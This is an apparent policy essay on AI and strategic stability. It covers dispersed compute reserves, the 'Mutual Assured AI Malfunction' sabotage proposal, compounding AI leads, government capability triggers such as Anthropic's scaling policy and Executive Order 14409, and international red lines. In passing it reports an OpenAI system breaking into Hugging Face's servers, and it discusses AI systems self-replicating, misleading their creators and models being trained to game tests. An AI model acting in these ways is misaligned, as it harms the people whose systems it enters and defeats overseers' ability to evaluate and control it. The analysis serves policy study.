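Suppose a government keeps computing power in reserve to run the AI models that defend its networks, and needs at least two sites working. A surprise attack leaves each site with a 30% chance of surviving. If each site's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least two of *n* sites survive is

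P = 1 − 0.7ⁿ − n × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

The formula calculates the chance that at least two sites survive by subtracting the chances that none or exactly one does from 1. The result rises from about 22% with three sites to 85% with ten, although no individual site is any safer.

Dispersal helps much less when each site is almost certain to fall. If each had a 1% chance of surviving, ten together would succeed only about 0.4% of the time. Rovere's ten bombers had this problem. A government should therefore first use hardening or concealment to give each site a reasonable chance of surviving.

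The calculation also assumes that the attacker must defeat each site separately. Suppose instead there is a 60% chance that the attacker knows of a software flaw shared by every site and can use it to disable them all at once. Otherwise, each site has the same 30% chance as before.

| Number of sites | Chance that two survive, no shared flaw | Chance that two survive, 60% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
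| 3 | 22% | 9% |
| 5 | 47% | 19% |
| 10 | 85% | 34% |
| 20 | 99% | 40% |

The shared flaw removes most of the gain from dispersal. Going from three sites to ten now adds 25 percentage points instead of 63, and going from ten to twenty adds only about six. No number of sites can raise the chance of success above 40%. If running different software at different sites cut the risk of a shared flaw from 60% to 20%, the government's ten sites would succeed 68% of the time.

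Variety has drawbacks, since engineers must maintain several systems and attackers have more programs to search for flaws. But shared weaknesses matter more here than they did for bombers, because an enemy can copy working malicious software with almost no effort, whereas an enemy with twenty missiles has to spread them more thinly as the number of targets grows. A rival's capability jump might also make it better at finding such flaws, which would raise the 60% without anyone noticing.

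### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a very different approach, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable any project that looks likely to give a rival sole control of a superintelligence. They might secretly corrupt a model's training or, in an extreme case, bomb a data centre. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being attacked.

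*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning for deterrence in a reply to critics. A state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not trust its promises to behave, so they would prefer sabotage to waiting. Sabotage would also be feasible, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. States that expected sabotage would be less likely to bid for dominance.

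Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the nuclear precedent. In the Cold War, each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. He also doubts the threat is credible, because without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. He also sees no obvious point at which a government should act.

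MAIM also depends heavily on information, because the saboteur has to learn about a project before it succeeds, when outsiders usually know least. If a government sabotaged its rival every time the hypothetical indicator described earlier raised an alarm, about 70% of its attacks would be responses to false alarms. Strengthening its own networks after a false alarm would mainly waste money.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create that danger with or without MAIM. Critics also say that victims could not identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by preemption, not retaliation, so the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody would learn who carried it out.

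Other critics complain that MAIM lacks a clear red line, a declared limit that brings consequences if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis had objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

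The comparison with the grid is imperfect because a government knows when its power has gone out, but would have to learn about a recursion from inside a foreign laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja propose mutual transparency and inspections, which could eventually provide that information, and expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards accepting them. Until then, MAIM restrains mainly the projects that rivals can see, and a secret algorithmic breakthrough could escape it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which states deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", but in that scenario all AI research is public.

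RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some theoretical support to the claim that states would be tempted by sabotage anyway. It starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet in a single round both choose sabotage. This result follows from the model's payoffs, so it cannot show how strong the temptation would be in practice. Real rivals also meet repeatedly, and fear of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile.

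MAIM and ride-out conflict most directly over data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because sabotage can restrain only a vulnerable project. Under ride-out, a government would protect the same facilities. It could reduce the conflict by hardening its networks and the computers that defend them while leaving its largest training sites exposed. It would then have to accept that a rival might destroy those sites by mistake.

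### What would count as retaliation

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The second-strike analogy has at least one large gap, because a nuclear second strike destroys cities, while it is much less clear how a surviving data centre could be used against an attacker.

A state whose AI industry is attacked could retaliate in kind against the attacker's. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that this threat would always deter, because a state that was losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own weaker industry to destroy its opponent's stronger one. Mazarr wants the victim to keep a wide range of tools for retaliation. For a nuclear power these include nuclear weapons, which probably help to deter a large, open attack on American or Chinese data centres. A nuclear threat is much less believable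 as a response to a corrupted training run, especially if nobody can prove who was responsible.

Much of the surviving capacity might be more useful for recovery than for retaliation. Defenders could use it to find intruders, repair software and keep the government working, and an attacker who expected this would have less to gain. This is closer to deterrence by denial, as Mueller describes it, than to a nuclear second strike.

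Wohlstetter's hurdles also apply to AI. Engineers can easily store copies of a model's weights in many places, but a copy is useless without chips and electricity to run it, staff who understand it, and working communications with the people who need it. Each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

### Whether a lead can compound

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI might improve itself during a war, in which case a country could survive a first strike and still fall further behind. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

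Suppose two states have equal AI capability, which doubles every six months on some agreed scale, and a surprise attack sets one of them back by a year. The victim is now behind by a factor of four. If both continue at the same pace, the factor stays at four and the victim remains a year behind, which may be tolerable. But if the attacker's AI speeds up research so that its capability doubles every three months, while the victim's still doubles every six, the attacker's lead grows to a factor of 16 after one year and 64 after two.

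The main objection to Rideout in *Analytical Evaluation Report* is that riding out the transition may merely postpone irrelevance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* extends this argument to nuclear powers. It claims that their weapons give them time to build a more secure deterrent, but that without a comparable AI base they will not build it fast enough. The RAND essay *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy* likewise argues that AGI will not allow as much time to adapt as nuclear weapons did.

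Mazarr expects a slower process, in which AI advances unevenly across fields and many advantages take years to become tangible because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must produce goods. This argument is good for weapons that have to be manufactured, but weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factory, and for AI research, where much of the product is better software. A country that feared a compounding lead would therefore have to preserve enough chips, models and researchers to keep improving its AI after an attack, which would cost more than preserving its defences alone.

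### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons may limit how far a state could turn a compounding AI lead into domination. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss whether nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI. If it did, even a much stronger state would be significantly limited in what it could impose on nuclear-armed rivals.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects nuclear second-strike capability to survive. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time, with thousands of machines and people performing as planned. AI Frontiers adds that the attacker would also have to stop the victim from launching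 on warning.

Long chains of uncertain steps tend to fail. If a first strike had a thousand essential steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the strike would succeed only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time, leaving roughly a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. A real attacker could add backups but could not test whether they were enough.

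A cyberattack would probably disable the rival's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system was repaired. A missile shield would leave the rival other ways to retaliate, including smuggled bombs and underwater drones. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, Fearon notes, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Fearon also points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with the United States, China or South Korea, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war between great powers even if it cared less about the dispute. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the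 weaker side can win if it cares more.

The argument depends on the defender having time to adapt. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the odds that a first strike against current nuclear forces would succeed, but expects the threatened state to respond. Some responses, such as adding decoys or keeping more bombers in the air, would be quick. Others would take much longer, as the eleven-year schedule for the first Columbia-class submarine suggests. A rival's rapidly compounding lead in AI would be most dangerous to a state that needed these slower responses.

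Fearon's argument also leaves out much of the world and many kinds of harm. It applies to states with well-protected nuclear forces. Most countries have no such forces and would have to rely on an ally's. Even a nuclear power could suffer damage short of invasion. Fearon expects AI to help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, to make propaganda more effective, and to help states penetrate each other's military computers.

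Mitre and Mueller both warn that leaders may also act on an exaggerated fear. If Beijing thought an American laboratory was close to making China's nuclear arsenal useless, it might attack the laboratory even if no such breakthrough was possible. Well-protected Chinese nuclear forces would make such an attack less likely, because leaders who trusted their deterrent would have less reason to act on a rumour.

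## Triggers that governments set in advance

A trigger is an explicit condition that, once met, sets off an action decided in advance. A government that might not believe a warning in time can use triggers to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to act. Officials can choose the condition in calm times, before they are arguing over a single frightening report.

### The parts of a trigger

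A complete trigger has six parts, and officials will have to improvise any part they leave out. The example in this table is invented.

| Part | What officials must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a dangerous model can do | Break into well-defended networks without human help |
| Test | How anyone would know | Government engineers run the model against copies of ten real networks |
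| Threshold | How much is too much | It breaks into three or more |
| Declaration | Who decides that the result counts | The head of the national cybersecurity agency, within a day |
| Action | What happens next | Power and water companies shut off remote access to their control systems |
| Ending | When the action stops | After 60 days, unless a minister renews it |

A test can be a poor proxy for the capability it is meant to measure. An earlier safety policy from Anthropic had a checkpoint for models able to do "a wide range" of advanced software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. According to the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a later company report instead drew a line at a 50% success rate on five tasks, and counted a task only if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The post describes difficulty working out whether this line was the threshold itself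 or a warning sign short of it. Five tasks are a small sample of a wide range. Counting one success in ten is easier to defend, since an attacker who can retry freely may need only one.

### If-then commitments

AI companies tried triggers before governments did. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on policies in which a company would state what safeguards it needed before building or releasing a model with a given capability. He later called these if-then commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

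The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was a strict rule of this kind. The company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or already had the safeguards that the threshold required. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Karnofsky (2026) explains the change, which he pushed for after joining the company, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks a careful developer gains little by stopping while others carry on. He also found that the old rule distorted judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not.

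Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure, and he has an interest in defending the new policy. But his admission that the pressure existed is awkward for his employer, which makes it more believable. Officials who had promised an expensive response would probably feel the same pressure.

His other lesson concerns what he calls a "grey zone", where the evidence neither rules out a danger nor demonstrates it. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A trigger can require action when officials cannot rule out a danger, or only when they can demonstrate it, and the second condition may be met years after the first.

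A government that responds to a dangerous foreign model by securing its own networks loses some money and convenience, but it does not give the rival a lead. This is an advantage over companies, whose promises to pause depend on what their competitors do, because a company that pauses may fall behind.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold concerns what a model can do, such as run a cyberattack without human help. A relative threshold concerns how developers compare, such as whether a rival is within three months of the leading laboratory.

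CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI, argues for measuring what Chinese systems can do instead of ranking them against American ones. A Chinese system that can run an autonomous cyber campaign threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. Rankings also encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Knowing what Chinese systems can do gives policymakers specific objectives.

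A trigger based on how far a rival trails the leader can fail to go off when the rival builds a dangerous model. If the rival always stays nine months behind, a trigger set at three months will never go off, yet the rival will have a model that can disable a power grid nine months after the leader does. The same trigger could also go off needlessly if the leader had a slow year and the gap closed without the rival building anything dangerous. Measuring the gap requires estimates of both sides' capabilities, and each estimate is uncertain when the best models are internal. For most governments, a trigger based on being several months behind the United States would already have gone off and would never reset.

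Some dangers still depend on how well others can defend against them. Mitre's wonder weapon matters because nobody else can counter it. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous to a country whose own tools have already found and repaired them. Officials can allow for this by testing what a foreign model can do against their networks as currently defended, though the result will change as the defences improve.

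### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert harm H if the danger is real, and the probability of danger is p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs p × H on average. The government should therefore act when

p > C / H

A measure that costs 2 units and would avert 50 units of harm is worth taking when the danger is more than 4% likely. One that costs 30 and would avert the same harm is worth taking only when the probability is above 60%. A government that sets its triggers this way would take the cheaper measures first, at lower probabilities of danger.

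The hypothetical intelligence indicator described earlier shows how such a ladder might work. The chance of a capability jump was 5% in an ordinary year, 30% after one alarm, and 77% when two independent indicators gave an alarm together. Suppose each step below would avert 50 units of harm that the others would not.

| Step | Cost | Worth taking above | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
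| Repair known software flaws faster | 2 | 4% | None beyond the usual 5% |
| Put network defenders on emergency shifts | 10 | 20% | One alarm |
| Cut essential services off from the internet | 30 | 60% | Two independent alarms |

The ordinary risk already justifies the first step, so a government should keep it in place all the time, as a standing defence, without waiting for a trigger. Triggers are useful for measures that would be wasteful in an ordinary year but worthwhile after an alarm.

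The rule counts only the additional harm a step would prevent. If cheaper measures had already reduced the possible damage from 50 to 25, a step costing 30 would not be worth taking even if the danger were certain.

Steps that a government cannot reverse need a stricter version, because a mistake does harm of its own. If acting on a false alarm would cause further damage F, the condition becomes

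p > (C + F) / (H + F)

Secretly sabotaging a foreign laboratory might cause a loss of 2 units and prevent a loss of 50 if the laboratory's project is dangerous. The government would then need to be more than 4% sure of the danger to justify acting. If sabotaging a harmless project would provoke a conflict that causes a further loss of 50, the government would need to be more than 52% sure. A reversible first step that causes little loss gives officials time to gather better evidence before they decide on anything drastic.

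Nobody knows the true values of p, H and F for advanced AI, but the rule is still useful for ranking measures and clarifying disagreements. Two ministers who disagree about a proposed step can use it to find out whether they differ over the danger or over the step's drawbacks.

### Executive Order 14409

American policy comes closest to a state trigger in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release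 it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Of the six parts, the order makes clear the capability and the person who declares it, but the test and the threshold are secret. The action is only a request, and access ends after 30 days at most. The order does not commit the government to do anything if its testers find something alarming. The time limit came partly from bargaining. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

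The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the testing framework the order required. It kept the benchmarks and thresholds classified and also withheld the framework itself, which is unclassified (*The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

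Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, because a developer cannot train a model to score just below an unknown threshold. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. This would add some delay but not require the government to publish the benchmark.

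The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that a government store of sensitive details about the models would attract attackers.

Other critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and officials approved users one by one. Gao (2026) recounts both episodes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" that a company cannot realistically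 refuse. Five Democratic senators asked for the basis of the action against Anthropic and for clear rules to replace changing, temporary instructions.

These episodes show that Washington can act quickly against a model without a public trigger. But companies cannot prepare for a rule they have not seen, and officials who decide case by case can also choose to do nothing.

### Foreign models

The framework does little to protect against a foreign rival. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it focuses on the leading American developers and exempts open-weight models. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, and a Chinese company with a closed model is unlikely to submit it to the NSA voluntarily.

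The US government tests some Chinese models outside this framework. By June 2026, the Commerce Department had published three assessments, each weeks or months after the model came out. CNAS wants such assessments within 72 hours of release, which would make a model's release a trigger for testing. None of the six recommendations in *Red Lines* specifies a test result that would oblige the government to take a particular defensive step.

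The European Union has a trigger that does cover foreign models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on any developer that offers such a model in Europe. A regulator can check whether a model exceeds this threshold without testing it, but an algorithmic breakthrough might produce a dangerous model well below it. Because the duties apply only to models offered in Europe, they would also give the EU little warning of a model that a foreign laboratory had not released.

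Governments outside the United States have a further reason to study Executive Order 14409, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) may spend a month with the most capable American models before any foreign government can try them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the testing programme. The Congressional Research Service expects reviewers to study offensive as well as defensive uses. If the Chinese government's triggers depend on public release, they would go off only after that month.

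### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, an advance that could itself lead to a capability jump. There are two ways to meet it. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

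The word "double" also needs a definition. Anthropic's policy uses it to mean as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. A reader who doubled the 9 would set the threshold at 18 and declare it met far too early. Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

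*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in an August risk report. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. No measure of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the decision had to depend on judgement.

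On November 5, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. On November 9, Anthropic published a safety report concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current models.

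The two statements are compatible. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10 because the policy included the words "or expect", and it would not have done so then if the policy had required observed acceleration. A rule that required a model capable of replacing the research staff would not have applied either, since the company did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that capability.

Including expectations in a trigger makes sense because, as Zinner points out, the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark results show it, so a company that waits for those results will decide too late. But a trigger based on expectations brings back the reliance on forecasts that triggers are meant to reduce. Anthropic can forecast its own models using its own data, but a foreign government would be guessing. Even METR, which had seen Anthropic's forecasts, could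 not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Governments would do better to let expected dangers trigger only their least burdensome steps and to require observed capabilities for more burdensome ones.

The declaration did not stop any work at Anthropic. At this threshold the company commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. These goals include ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the logs for threats. Anthropic made the declaration about nine months after it removed the implied promise to pause. This fits Karnofsky's view that people assess risks more honestly when the consequences are bearable. But it is a single case, and the acceleration may have become too obvious to deny.

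The filing gave China and other governments rare public notice of progress inside an American laboratory. Anthropic made the filing because it was preparing to sell shares. The company did not identify the future models or say when it expected them.

### Gaming and stale thresholds

A rival that knows the test can train its model to fail, or publish a weaker version and keep the better one. It might also publish something that looks dangerous so that other countries spend money responding. Governments can reduce these problems by announcing which capability will trigger which action, while keeping the test tasks secret and changing them often. These measures don't help if the rival never releases the model.

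Progress also makes thresholds out of date. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, note that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes, about 27 times as long. In that time, the lower end of Anthropic's old range of two to eight hours went from far out of reach to ordinary. A threshold that a government sets too low will soon cover nearly every new model, and officials will learn to ignore it. An expiry date would at least force them to review it. Six months may be reasonable for a test of cyber skills, while a rule about who has authority to act can last much longer.

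### Leaders and automatic rules

No trigger can make a leader act. The NSA's director can decline to designate a model, and a minister can order another test and wait for the result. For steps that require few resources, the best remedy is to reverse the default, so that the action starts when the test result arrives and stops only if a named official cancels it in writing. Egan and colleagues recommend preparing contingency plans so that officials can act quickly in a crisis, which would remove the excuse that no option was ready.

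A trigger can also go off when there is no threat. Suppose foreign developers release 40 notable models a year and the test wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The chance of at least one false trigger in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate to flag the model too would cut this to under 2%. The added delay would be justified only if the trigger leads to a major response.

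Two countries' triggers might also set each other off. If the United States disconnected networks and moved computing power to military use after testing a Chinese model, China might take this as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert. That alert could meet an American condition for going further. Governments should therefore automate only steps confined to their own systems, and should require their leaders to decide at the time on any step that affects a rival's. A government could also announce beforehand that its first steps are defensive and end after a fixed period. This would make the steps less alarming, but an attacker would also know how long to wait.

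## International red lines for AI

A trigger commits a government to its own next step, while a red line sets a limit for others. Red lines seem to suit a world without strategic warning, because nobody has to forecast who will cross one or when. Somebody must still detect the crossing, and how hard that is depends on whether the line limits how people use AI, how AI behaves or what AI can do.

### Use, behaviour and capability

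A limit on use covers what people do with AI, such as handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine. A limit on behaviour covers what an AI system does without instructions, such as copying itself to outside computers. A limit on capability covers what a system could do, even if it has never done it.

| Limit on | Example | Evidence of a crossing | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No AI system may order a nuclear launch | Command procedures, software, testimony from officers | The state concerned, perhaps foreign spies |
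| Behaviour | No AI system may copy itself without permission | Activity logs, stray copies on other computers | The developer, the owners of those computers |
| Capability | No AI system may be able to break into well-defended networks alone | A test in which it does so | Anyone who can run the model |

Outsiders may have no way to check whether a state is obeying a limit on how it uses AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The public learned little about it until Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst, described it in 1993. Perimeter apparently left the final decision to officers in a bunker, so it might have complied with a rule requiring human control, but no foreign inspector could have confirmed that.

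Evidence about an AI system's behaviour usually appears after something has gone wrong, and it can be ambiguous. When an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face's servers, many experts first suspected a foreign government. A government that had ordered an attack could also falsely blame a runaway AI. To prove that a system acted alone, investigators would need its logs, which its developer controls.

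Testing can reveal a capability before anyone gets hurt, which is a large advantage, but it requires access to the model. A successful break-in during a test shows that the model can do it, but repeated failures don't rule the capability out, because the testers may have used the model badly.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

Chinese and Western scientists drew up an early list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, among the signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton won the Turing Award, a top prize in computing, for their research on neural networks.

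IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human "approval and assistance". They also must not take actions to "unduly increase" their power and influence, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK also reports a red line against systems that could autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The last red line would bar systems from misleading their creators about how likely they are to cross the others.

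The list limits both capabilities and actions. The rule on copying covers what a system would "be able to" do, so a laboratory test could show a violation, whereas the rule on power covers only actions, so a system would have to seize some influence before breaking it. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" also leave a lot open to dispute. Signatories could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion caused "equivalent harm".

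According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the statement. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, spoke of an "urgent need" for consensus on international red lines. So the idea had Chinese support well before the presidents discussed it, though the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

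The best-known campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

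The campaign does not endorse any particular line, which probably made it easier to sign. Its examples of forbidden uses include mass surveillance, lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and giving AI authority over nuclear launches. It also gives examples of forbidden "behaviours", such as developing systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation or that nobody can shut down, but these are limits on capability.

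One example of a red line would bar the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This describes the danger sensibly, but whether a model crosses the line depends partly on how quickly other people fix their software. A developer could comply in March and be in breach by June because a few large companies fell behind on repairs.

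### What governments have agreed

The clearest official limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use them.

Progress since then has been slow. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Xi then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the governments promised further talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes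 "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second would allow much autonomy in smaller operations, and a commander who approved a computer's plan in five seconds would arguably satisfy either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

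These understandings are closer to shared principles than to red lines, because officials have not described any penalty for breaking them. They also forbid things that both governments say they do not want to do. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier where AI meets nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. That is plausible, since both sides would give up little they value by keeping a human in charge of launches, and much more by accepting a limit on how capable AI may become.

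The incident channel may prove more useful than the principles. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. A call through the channel could not prove the interference was accidental, but it could give a frightened government a reason to wait.

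UN officials have asked for more than member states have agreed to. UN human rights chief Volker Türk told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that AI needs agreed international red lines, and Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification. On November 23, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His timetable implies that the Global Call's deadline will pass without the agreement it sought. The summit's call to action dealt mainly with investment in AI for poorer countries.

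### Tripwires and small steps

Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how a limit can hold with little force behind it. A few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if they had died there, no president could easily have stayed out of the war. The garrison was a tripwire, a small obstacle that almost guarantees a larger response when an attacker hits it. It needed no strategic warning because the attack itself would trigger it.

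AI has no obvious equivalent of the Western garrison in West Berlin. Soviet tanks could not have entered the city without meeting Western soldiers, but a company can train a forbidden model without touching anything that belongs to a foreign government.

Schelling also described how rivals get around limits by advancing in small steps. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single movement seems worth a fight. He thought limits last better when they rest on a difference of kind rather than degree. Enemies can keep to a rule of "no gas" without talking to each other, but a rule allowing "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

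By this standard, a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is a fairly strong line. The Beijing rule on self-improvement is much weaker. Suppose a laboratory's researchers write half the code for its next model and AI writes the rest. A year later the researchers only review the code, and a year after that one manager approves the whole project once a week. Humans have given "approval and assistance" throughout, although AI now does nearly all the work, and a rival would struggle to identify when the laboratory crossed the line.

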